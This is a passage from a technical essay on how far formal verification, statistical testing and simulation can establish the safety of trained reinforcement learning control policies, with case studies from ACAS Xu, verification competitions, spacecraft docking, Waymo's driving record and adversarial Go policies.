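Methods can cover larger problems if they only have to limit how likely a failure is. For policies that choose their actions partly at random, Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the states into cells and calculate the lowest and highest probability of each action within a cell. If the policy shuts the valve with 1% probability in one part of a cell and 3% in another, the calculation uses whichever value makes failure more likely. This gives an upper limit on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. Large cells make this limit too high to be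 useful, so the program splits them, which takes more time.

This limit is sound as long as the model of the environment is right. Other probabilistic methods test a random sample of inputs and give a result such as "with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.1% of the states in *X* lead to an unsafe output". This result has a small chance of being false.

An assessor could object that the tank might spend more than 0.1% of its time in the unsafe 0.1% of states, because the policy might steer it there and hold it. A short time horizon is also a problem. Suppose a proof limits the probability of an overflow to one in a million for each minute of operation. Over an hour this adds up to as much as 60 in a million, while even SIL 1 allows a continuously operating function no more than 10 dangerous failures in a million hours. In aviation, DO-178C doesn't assign failure rates to software, so it is unclear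 where such a number would fit into the evidence.

Probabilistic results may be more useful in the process industries, where the safety target is a failure rate. An operator with good records of inflow surges could combine them with a sound limit on how the policy responds. The operator would still have to justify the frequencies in the model, and the frequencies of rare fault combinations are the hardest to estimate.

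### What every proof assumes

Sidrane and Tumova state that formal analysis guarantees correctness only relative to a model of the system and a specification. Engineers supply both, and a solver cannot check whether either is right.

The barrier proof for the tank relied on the valve passing 11.4 litres a second at 1.3 metres. If dirt cuts the flow by a fifth, the fully open valve passes only 9.1 litres a second at that level and 9.5 at 1.4 metres. With an inflow of 10 litres a second, the tank overflows even though the policy behaves as the solver proved it would.

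Engineers can allow for some of this by proving the result for a range of plants. With a loss of up to 15%, the open valve still balances the maximum inflow just below 1.4 metres, so the limit holds for any valve in that range. The method of Everett and colleagues similarly allows for disturbances and sensor errors if the user can state their maximum size. Wider ranges produce larger reachable sets, until the proof fails. The proof also depends on the operator maintaining the valve so that it stays within the range, and it cannot cover an effect that the model leaves out.

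The safety property can be wrong too. The exception for a falling level seemed harmless, but it allowed the tank to overflow, and a solver could still have proved that the policy satisfied the property. The notation can also cause mistakes. Liu and colleagues use *Y* for the allowed outputs, while Marzari and colleagues define it as the unsafe outputs but then use it for the safe ones in an example about a robot facing an obstacle. A solver that applied their definition to that example would report a violation whenever the robot correctly turned away.

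Such mistakes have also appeared in published results. Amir and colleagues chose computer networking for their case studies partly because the policies there have inputs with clear meanings, which makes properties easier to write. One of those policies, Aurora, controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) reports that the whiRL papers encoded a property of Aurora incorrectly, and the whiRL researchers confirmed the error. The paper's tool has a more readable language for properties and can run several solvers on the same problem. Using several solvers protects against a bug in one of them, but not against an incorrect property, since they would all check the same one.

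## What experiments in verifying trained policies have achieved

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its decisions originally came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. The table came from dynamic programming, which works out the best decision in each state of a model from the value of the states that can follow. Because the networks only compress that table, they are not DRL policies, although Marzari and colleagues group them with reinforcement learning policies in their survey.

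### ACAS Xu: from days to seconds

Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks it uses.

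Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. In 2017 Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the networks:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
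| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
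| Consistent advice in a particular region (three properties) | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

The times exclude the five searches that timed out. The other 166 took about ten days of computing in total. General-purpose solvers did much worse. On eight simpler queries with a four-hour limit, two solvers solved none, two solved two each, and a commercial optimiser solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds.

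The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. The property was stricter than the system needed, and recognising this required an understanding of the system.

ACAS Xu probably became the standard test because it has a real aviation purpose, its inputs have physical meanings, and its networks are small but still hard to check. The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, uses the same ten properties in 186 queries, and its latest edition allowed 116 seconds for each query. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. The tools proved that the property held in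 139 queries and found violations in the other 47. On each of the first 45 queries, the fastest tool needed less than three seconds. Some of the improvement comes from newer hardware, since most of the tools now use graphics processors.

All these queries concern single decisions, so none of the proofs shows that two aircraft will miss each other.

### What the best tools could solve in 2026

VNN-COMP has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later, there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Some of the benchmarks are closer to control than others:

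| Benchmark | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Queries | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing with generated camera images | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
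| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80%, all violations |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

The first two benchmarks are the most relevant to DRL because they cover the closed loop. In both, the designers built the machine's behaviour into the network, so a tool made to check single decisions can also check whether a safety certificate still holds after the next step. The certificates have to hold throughout a bounded state space, not just near a few sample states. Three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six and finding violations in the other six.

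The quadrotor queries were much harder for most tools, although the network is tiny. Two tools solved all 80, taking about half a minute or less per query, and the next best solved nine. These queries represent the quadrotor as a small ReLU network that approximates the real equations of motion, so a proof applies only to the approximation. Engineers would have to show separately how far the approximation can differ from the aircraft.

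The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries on VGG16, but some of them allowed only a single pixel to change. So small a set of inputs leaves few ReLU units undecided, even in a huge network. In another benchmark, for indoor robots, the best tools solved 99 of 100 queries. That benchmark covers camera movements as small as 0.01 millimetres, a distance that a robot moving at 1 metre a second travels in 10 microseconds.

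The taxiing benchmark replaces the camera with a second network that generates images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined generator and controller have only four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 queries. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they do not apply to a snowy taxiway if the generator never learned to generate snow.

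### How far to trust the tools

A company that uses a proof as safety evidence also has to trust the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One had 955 such results because of a last-minute bug, NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. Unlike a reported violation, a report that no violation exists is not easy to check, so Ladner and colleagues' long-term goals for the competition include proofs that another program can verify.

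On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the winner of the competition managed 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "safe" would rarely lose points there. ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, though its lead on this one may simply be due to a better method for this kind of network.

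The tools are also becoming easier to build. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 queries in the main track without an incorrect result. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If software of this quality can be written in two months, a shortage of tools is unlikely to limit the verification of small policies for long.

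Another competition, ARCH-COMP, covers the closed loop more directly. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), it has an annual category for neural networks that control a plant, typically one described by differential equations. Marzari and colleagues' remark that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks is therefore somewhat too strong, though no set of closed-loop problems is as established as ACAS Xu.

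### A docking policy small enough to prove

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most detailed experiments on a policy trained by DRL. The team worked with GE Aerospace Research and the US Air Force Research Laboratory on a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft that has to dock with another. The policy receives the spacecraft's position and velocity in two dimensions and sets the thrust in each direction. The spacecraft must reach a square 0.7 metres wide around the target while keeping its speed below a limit that falls from about 0.5 metres a second at 150 metres away to 0.2 at the target.

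The team started with an existing policy with two hidden layers of 256 units. Verification took a long time and found counterexamples in many regions. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started less than a metre from the target, moved steadily away and turned round only after many steps.

They then changed the policy to make it easier to verify:

- They reduced each hidden layer from 256 units to 20, which cuts the adjustable numbers from roughly 68,000 to about 600.
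- They replaced the smooth activation functions with ReLU, which most verification tools support.
- They removed two inputs, the current speed and the speed limit, to make irregular trajectories less likely.
- They rewarded progress in Manhattan distance, the sum of the distances along the two axes, which is easier for a solver to handle than straight-line distance.
- They started training runs within 5 metres of the target instead of 150.

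The new policy flew almost straight to the target from the same starting point. Using k-induction, the team proved that within 12 steps either the Manhattan distance or the speed, also summed over the two axes, must fall by a minimum amount. They divided the states into 71 regions. Verification took about four hours in total, with a median of 1.8 seconds per region and a maximum of 72 minutes. The regions near the target were the hardest to verify.

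If this property holds in every state, the spacecraft must eventually begin to move towards the target, because its speed cannot keep falling forever. To prove that it docks, Mandal and colleagues would also have to prove that it keeps getting closer once it has started, which they left to future work. Along each axis, the computation covered positions within 25 metres and speeds up to 0.2 metres a second. The result does not cover a spacecraft that drifts out of this range.

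The same group obtained a stronger result with a neural Lyapunov barrier certificate, a second network that combines the conditions of a Lyapunov function and a barrier certificate. They trained it together with the policy. A verifier searched for states that broke the conditions, the team added those states to the training data, and they repeated this until the verifier found no more. This established that the spacecraft docks and respects the speed limit. Mandal and colleagues call these their most complete verification results.

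They also report that they could not find a sequence of reachable sets that ended inside the docking region. When they divided the states into a grid, the analysis found loops that might never reach the target, and every cell seemed to have a path out of the grid. At least some of these paths out were products of the approximation, and finer grids did not remove them. When they tried polar coordinates, the equations became too complex for the solver.

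Mandal and colleagues considered their task and controller more complex than those in earlier work on formally verified controllers. The policy they verified with k-induction had 40 hidden units.

### Policies that play from the screen

Policies that work from images are far larger. The standard network for learning Atari games from the screen has 28,224 inputs, more than 21,000 ReLU units and about 1.7 million weights. In *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) tried to make such policies easier to verify by binarising them, or restricting most of the weights and the signals between layers to two values.

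Researchers took 50 frames from the game Q\*bert and tried to prove, within 30 minutes per query, that a slight change in brightness would not alter the chosen action. They succeeded on none of the frames for the standard network, 39 for a binarised network with the same layout, and 26 for a binarised network with two more layers.

The network that was easiest to verify was much worse at the game. It scored 498 points on average, compared with 2,017 for the standard network and 2,033 for the larger binarised one. The larger network recovered the lost performance but yielded a third fewer proofs.

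Lazarus and Kochenderfer used different tools for the standard and binarised networks, so the networks do not account for the whole difference in their comparison. Today's tools would probably do better on the standard network, since the best one settles 80% of the CIFAR-100 queries, which involve larger networks, within 100 seconds each. Properties of binarised networks can still be hard to prove. In VNN-COMP 2026, no tool proved any of the 45 queries on binarised traffic-sign classifiers, although α,β-CROWN found violations in 36.

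The property was also very modest, covering only changes that added up, across the whole image, to no more than 1% of the brightness range of a single pixel. A proof of this kind shows that a tiny disturbance will not change the action in that frame, but the action could still be a bad one.

### Probabilistic guarantees over a few steps

Bacci and Parker tested their method for policies that choose actions partly at random on three small control tasks. Each policy had two hidden layers. The number of steps was typically the most they could check within three hours. The table gives their tightest limit for each task:

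| Task | Units per layer | Steps covered | Upper limit on probability of failure | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, narrow range of starts | 32 | 20 | 0 | 1 minute |
| Keep a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 32 | 20 | 0 | 33 minutes |
| Follow another car without hitting it | 64 | 7 | 3.1% | 152 minutes |
| Balance a pendulum | 64 | 6 | 5.7% | 69 minutes |

The shape of the sets made a large difference. For the ball with a wide range of starting states, using octagons proved that failure was impossible within 20 steps. For the same policy, using boxes took about as long but showed only that the probability of failure was at most 63%, which is useless as a safety argument.

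The car task shows how a guarantee over a short horizon can miss a later collision. The car in front drives at a constant 28 metres a second. The policy's car may start 3 metres behind it at 32 metres a second, and it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It would gain 8 metres on the car in front before slowing to the same speed, so a collision from that start is certain, and it happens after about 0.84 seconds. A limit of 3.1% can therefore be correct only if the seven steps end before then. The guarantee is valid for those steps, but an assessor who ignored the horizon would badly misread it.

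### Screening policies and mapping their failures

Verification can also help developers choose between policies. Amir, Corsi and colleagues used it in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2023) to screen many policies for a mobile robot, and few, if any, satisfied every property they checked. This suggests that developers should expect to train and check many policies before they find an acceptable one, if they find one at all.

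In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) compared policies with each other instead of with a written requirement. They trained several networks independently for the same task, then used a verifier to find the largest disagreement between each pair over a whole range of inputs. They repeatedly removed the quarter of the remaining networks that disagreed most with the rest. The method effectively ranked policies by how well they performed in unfamiliar conditions in two simple control tasks and in Aurora, the internet traffic controller.

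This is useful when nobody can write down the correct action, as with the valve position on the solvent tank. However, it works only if the networks make different mistakes. If developers trained ten tank policies in a simulator that left out overflow, all ten might choose the same dangerous action. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 45 pairs for 10 policies to 780 for 40. Each pair needs a series of queries on a network about twice the usual size.

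Other tools map every state in which a policy chooses an unsafe action, and the survey by Marzari and colleagues compares several. For a network that gives vertical collision-avoidance advice, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe region. An approximate method called PREMAP covered 91% of it in 13 seconds. On Dubin's rejoin, one of the harder tasks in the comparison, PREMAP covered 79% in 656 seconds, while a probabilistic tool covered 90% in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3%.

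These maps are incomplete as safety evidence. If a map covered 79% of the unsafe region and a backup controller took over only in the marked states, the policy would still control the system in the other 21% of that region.

### How the choice of examples affects the results

Researchers often adapt networks so that verification tools can handle them. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers networks that make decisions inside computer systems, such as choosing the quality of a video stream. Some of the original designs switched between several networks, which the tools could not easily handle, so the researchers trained a single larger network instead. For another benchmark, researchers replaced the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers. A high score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't mean the tools could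 verify the original systems.

The selection of test cases can also make the tools look worse than they are. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a basic method could already verify, so the 80% success rate applies only to the harder cases. For another benchmark, one researcher ran 60,000 queries on image classifiers, and 5% were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds. The final benchmark has 60 queries, 18 of them from that unsolved 5%, and the best tool solved 63% of the 60.

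Experiments on DRL policies are probably more biased, because researchers choose the task, the network and the property themselves, and often don't publish failed attempts. The account of the failed docking proofs is an exception. Nobody has taken a representative sample of policies that companies want to use and measured how many of them current tools can verify.

Even so, the results show fairly clearly which policies current tools can verify. The solvent tank policy, with three inputs and 4,481 adjustable numbers, is about the size of the largest safety-certificate networks in VNN-COMP and smaller than an ACAS Xu network. A current tool could probably determine in seconds or minutes whether the policy meets its 1.3-metre requirement. For a policy this small, it would take longer to write the right requirement and to measure the valve and the inflow well enough to trust the tank model.

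Three kinds of policy are still much harder to verify. Camera-based policies have thousands of inputs, and existing proofs cover only tiny changes to an image or images produced by a generator. Policies that have to stay safe for hours need a certificate or some other proof without a time limit, because the probabilistic experiments reached only 6 to 20 steps. Marzari and colleagues identify the third kind, policies with internal memory, whose decisions depend on everything they have observed so far.

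Even for the smallest policies, it is uncertain how well the model used in the proof matches the real machine. The docking proofs used a linear approximation of orbital motion, the bouncing-ball and pendulum proofs used simulated physics, and the quadrotor proofs used a network that imitates the aircraft. None of these experiments compared its model with measurements from a real machine.

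## What testing and simulation can and cannot establish

Developers can test a policy of any size, because a test needs only the policy's outputs, not an analysis of its weights. Testing on the real machine also removes the need to show that a mathematical model matches it. But a test covers only the situations that arise in it, and the failures that matter most are so rare that the machine may wear out before one occurs.

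### How long a clean run has to be

Suppose a policy fails at random moments, *p* times an hour on average. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without a failure is

P(no failure) = exp(−*pT*)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, an engineer needs a clean run so long that a policy with rate *p* would achieve it only 5% of the time. Setting exp(−*pT*) to 0.05 gives

*T* = ln(20) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

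To show that the dangerous failure rate is below one in a million hours, the engineer therefore needs about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years on one solvent tank. Demonstrating aviation's target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours, takes about 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. If the policy fails once during the run, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7.

A frozen policy fails systematically, but the rule treats its failures as random because the plant determines when the dangerous states occur. Butler and Finelli made this point about conventional programs in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing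 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the wait enough, because the common faults appear first and each later one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate fell as programmers removed its first six bugs, and extended the trend to the same target. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

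According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), if an assessor knows only that a system has run for *T* hours without failure, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is *T*/(*T* + *t*). A thousand hours without failure therefore gives only an even chance of surviving the next thousand. To be much more confident, the assessor needs good reasons from outside the test.

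The rule also works for a safety function that acts only on demand, with demands in place of hours. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) mentions British nuclear guidance that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A team could support that figure with 30,000 realistic simulated emergencies. The paper also reports that the protection system for a reactor proposed in Britain needed a failure rate of one in a billion demands, which would take 3 billion simulated emergencies to support.

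### Why conventional software gets by without such tests

The software in today's airliners was not tested for 340,000 years either. The committee that wrote the forerunners of DO-178C looked for a way to estimate the probability of software errors but found none it trusted, so it relied on a disciplined development process. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

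Littlewood and Strigini did not think a good development process was an adequate substitute for testing. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all *n* of its past uses, and an assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that the method succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 92%. In 2011 they added that engineers who use IEC 61508 still did not agree on how reliable a system is likely to be if its developers followed the practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL).

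A DRL developer would be partly right to object that assessors are asking for a kind of proof that was never required for conventional software. But Littlewood and Strigini also list features that justify some confidence in a conventional design, such as simplicity and small changes from an earlier version that people already trust. The PID controller for the solvent tank has both, since an engineer can read its formula and thousands of similar loops have run for decades. The policy's 4,481 numbers come out of training with no readable design, and few similar policies have a service record, so far more of the evidence has to come from testing.

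A long record in service does not fully establish that a system is reliable either. Littlewood and Strigini cite the American telephone network as an example of very reliable complex software. Its switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

### What 271 million miles on the road established

Road vehicles are the best case for learning about safety from use, because there are many of them and people already accept a known rate of crashes. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers in the United States. It used a human baseline of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

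| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

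The first row is the 3/*p* rule with miles in place of hours. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock cited neither of the 1993 papers, because aerospace engineers had worked through the same problem more than 20 years earlier.

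Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now covered almost the distance in the first row. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that the company's own analysis of 271 million driverless miles found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together, these figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes, against about 1,025 expected for human drivers.

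For injuries, 271 million miles is more than any row of the table requires, and the difference is far larger than 20%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a similar finding from an independent study, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. For deaths, 271 million miles is still slightly too few, even if nobody died. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and analysts would first have to agree whether to count a crash that another driver caused.

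The size of the benefit also depends on the benchmark. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, whereas the national rate Kalra and Paddock used is 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. Waymo's higher figure is reasonable because city streets have more crashes per mile than the average American road and many injuries go unreported. Still, Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that human crash rates vary widely with conditions and that companies have an incentive to choose a baseline that makes their vehicles look safer.

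An excellent average can also hide a dangerous situation. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Freeway rides were available in only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Problems on freeways could therefore have little effect on the overall figures.

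Waymo's record is not evidence that a policy trained mainly by trial and error is safe. Its researchers have published work on learned driving that relies heavily on imitation. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a network on about 30 million examples of human driving, adding artificial mishaps so that it learned to recover. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using simple rewards for safe driving. This reduced failures in the hardest scenarios by more than 38% compared with imitation alone, but only in simulation. Neither paper establishes how much of the driverless fleet's software comes from reinforcement learning.

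The record shows how far a large fleet falls short of aviation's targets. At 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles take about 10.8 million hours. Even if no failures occurred in that time, it would only support a failure rate below one in 3.6 million hours, and aviation's target for catastrophic failures is nearly 280 times stricter. A fleet of airliners would not fly enough hours to demonstrate that target either. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a system failing once in a billion hours has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. This implies that the fleet flies around 100 million hours in total, so the rule would require 30 such fleets to demonstrate the target.

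Regulators can let driverless taxis onto the road gradually because human drivers crash often enough that the two can be compared within a few years, and because one crash rarely kills many people. Conventional airliner controls have such a good safety record that a trial long enough to compare a learned controller with them would put many passengers at risk before it produced a result. The comparison would be even harder for nuclear reactors, because there are fewer of them and their designs differ.

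### Simulated hours are cheap

Simulation can produce far more hours of testing than any fleet. In 1993 Butler and Finelli calculated that a system making one decision a second would need 114,000 years of testing for their one-in-a-billion target, even if each test took only a tenth of a second. But simulating one second of the solvent tank takes only a few thousand multiplications. If one modern processor core can simulate a million seconds of tank operation every second, it can simulate 3 billion hours in about 125 days, and 125 cores can do it in about a day.

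This doesn't work for every machine. If a simulator has to generate realistic camera images and runs no faster than real time, 10,000 copies would take 34 years to reach 3 billion hours. For small process controllers, though, computing time no longer limits testing. Littlewood and Strigini recognised this change in 2011 and argued that other doubts now matter more, such as whether the test set-up is trustworthy and whether the program that checks each result ever misses a failure. They also objected to readers taking their 1993 paper to set one numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

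### Searching for rare failures

Engineers can make better use of simulated hours by concentrating on the dangerous ones. Suppose the tank overflows only when three independent inflow surges coincide, each with a probability of 1 in 100 per run. Ordinary simulation then needs a million runs on average to find one overflow.

With *importance sampling*, the engineer makes the rare events more common and then corrects for it. If each surge has a probability of one half, one run in eight overflows. The engineer gives each overflow a weight of

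(0.01 / 0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶

which brings the estimate back to ⅛ × 8 × 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. A thousand runs produce about 125 overflows, enough to estimate the rate to within about a sixth. The engineer had to know that surges were the danger, however. If a slowly drifting level sensor can also cause an overflow, and the altered simulation doesn't make drift more common, the estimate will probably leave those overflows out.

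*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the dangerous combination automatically. A search algorithm, often reinforcement learning itself, chooses the disturbances in the simulator while the controller under test responds. The search algorithm earns reward for causing a failure or coming close to one, and loses reward for choosing disturbances that are unlikely in reality. For the tank, it might find that the most likely cause of an overflow is a moderate surge while the sensor reads two centimetres low. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The search found plausible encounters that ended in near mid-air collisions.

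A failure found this way is real, at least within the simulator, but a search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence because it may have missed the scenarios in which the system fails. Marzari and colleagues make the same point about empirical validation in general and therefore consider formal verification essential for safety-critical uses.

### The simulator gap sets the limit

Neither more hours nor a better search can find a failure that the simulator cannot produce. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to allow for this, which is to assume that the system fails whenever reality breaks one of the assumptions behind the test. For a simulator, this gives

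real failure rate ≤ failure rate in simulated conditions + rate at which the plant leaves those conditions

Suppose 3 billion simulated hours without an overflow put the first term below one in a billion hours. In the simulator, dirt never reduces the flow through the valve by more than 15%, but on the real tank a larger reduction happens about once in 50 years, or 438,000 hours. The second term is then about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, more than 2,000 times the first. Another billion simulated hours would make no useful difference. Cleaning the valve regularly or adding worse blockages to the simulator would help much more.

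The 3/*p* rule also applies to the second term. To show from observation that the plant leaves the simulated conditions less than once in a million hours, engineers need 3 million hours in which it never left them. However, they may not have to collect those hours with the new policy. A hundred similar tanks with 20 years of maintenance records provide 17.5 million hours of evidence about blocked valves and inflow surges, whatever controllers the tanks used. These records are less useful for conditions that the policy itself causes, such as wear from more frequent valve movements.

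In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI measured the gap between a policy's performance in simulation and on a real robot. It trained a policy in simulation to turn a block in a robot hand to as many as 50 requested positions in a row. To prepare the policy for the real hand, OpenAI varied the simulator's friction, weights, delays and other properties. One version of the policy averaged about 44 turns in simulation but only about 26 on the real hand. A policy trained without these variations managed about one turn on the real hand.

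Varying the simulator helped, but a large gap remained between simulated and real performance. An assessor who saw only the simulated score would have greatly overestimated how well the policy worked. The researchers could measure the gap because dropped blocks are common and harmless. For an accident that happens once in a million hours, directly comparing the simulated and real failure rates would require the real-world testing that simulation was supposed to replace.

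### Failures that average scores hide

Two policies trained with the same algorithm, simulator and reward can behave differently. Amir and colleagues attribute this to chance in training, including the random order of the examples. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average results differed so much that the groups looked like two different algorithms.

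Test evidence therefore belongs to one set of weights and does not carry over to the next policy from the same process. The differences can also mislead developers who train many policies and pick one that passes. By design, a policy whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a 3/*p* test by luck. If a company trains 20 such policies, the chance that at least one of them passes is

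1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Developers can avoid this by using one set of tests to choose a policy and then running the full acceptance test on that policy alone, with new random conditions.

Experiments with game-playing policies have exposed more serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) studied policies that had learned contests between simulated humanoid robots by playing against copies of themselves. The researchers trained new opponents to beat these policies, using less than 3% as many training steps as the original policies had needed. The new opponents often won without playing the game well. Their odd movements caused the other robot to fall over or act erratically, and some of the beaten policies did better when the researchers hid the opponent's position from them.

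The same weakness exists in much stronger policies. The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs could beat that opponent. The opponent steered the game into a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged. Millions of games of self-play and many matches against strong players had not revealed the problem.

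KataGo's developers and other researchers then tried to repair the program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions that exposed the weakness, repeated training against new opponents, and a different type of network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents could still beat every repaired version.

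These win rates are not failure rates for a plant, because a solvent tank has no opponent. Changes in the weather and the upstream process aren't chosen to exploit the policy's weakest state, so a state that a determined opponent can force in almost every game might occur by chance once in a million years. A SIL depends on how often failures occur. An attacker who gained control of the plant's sensors could act as the opponent, but a security assessment would have to cover that risk for a PID loop as well.

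Two findings do apply to a plant. First, high average performance is weak evidence that a policy will handle unusual states, even after an enormous amount of training. Second, the failed defences suggest that adding a known dangerous state to the training does not necessarily fix the problem, because the new policy may handle that state correctly and still fail in a similar one. Adaptive stress testing is useful here because it repeats the search for dangerous states on the new policy, using realistic disturbances.

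### Starting again after each retraining

After any change to a tested system, it is unclear how much of the old evidence still applies. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair could make conventional software. They saw no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure. In some large systems, reliability stops improving after many repairs because a new repair is as likely to do harm as good.

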